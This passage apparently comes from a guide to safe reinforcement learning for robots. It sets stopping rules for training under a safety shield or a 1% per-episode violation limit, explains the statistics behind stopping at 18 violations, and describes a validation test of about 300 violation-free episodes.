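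Before training begins, the designer should set the rules for stopping it. With an absolute shield, a single violation proves that the model, the sensors or the software is wrong, so training should stop immediately. With a limit of 1% per episode, if the guarantee holds, we would expect at most ten violations in 1,000 episodes, and the chance of 18 or more is below 1.5%. If the true rate is 3%, the count will reach 18 more than 99% of the time. Stopping at the 18th violation is therefore a reasonable rule, and it remains valid if the policy changes during those episodes, because the guarantee limits the risk in each episode.

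The owner should also set a maximum for the total number of violations, including those from preparatory runs, and end training when the robot reaches it, even if every episode stayed within its own limit. Learning should end earlier if the reward has stopped improving, since further exploration adds violations without much benefit. The designer can then switch off exploration, freeze the policy, leave any shield running and begin the test. For a limit of 1%, the test requires about 300 new episodes without a violation. If the robot starts learning again after the test, the result does not apply to its new policy.
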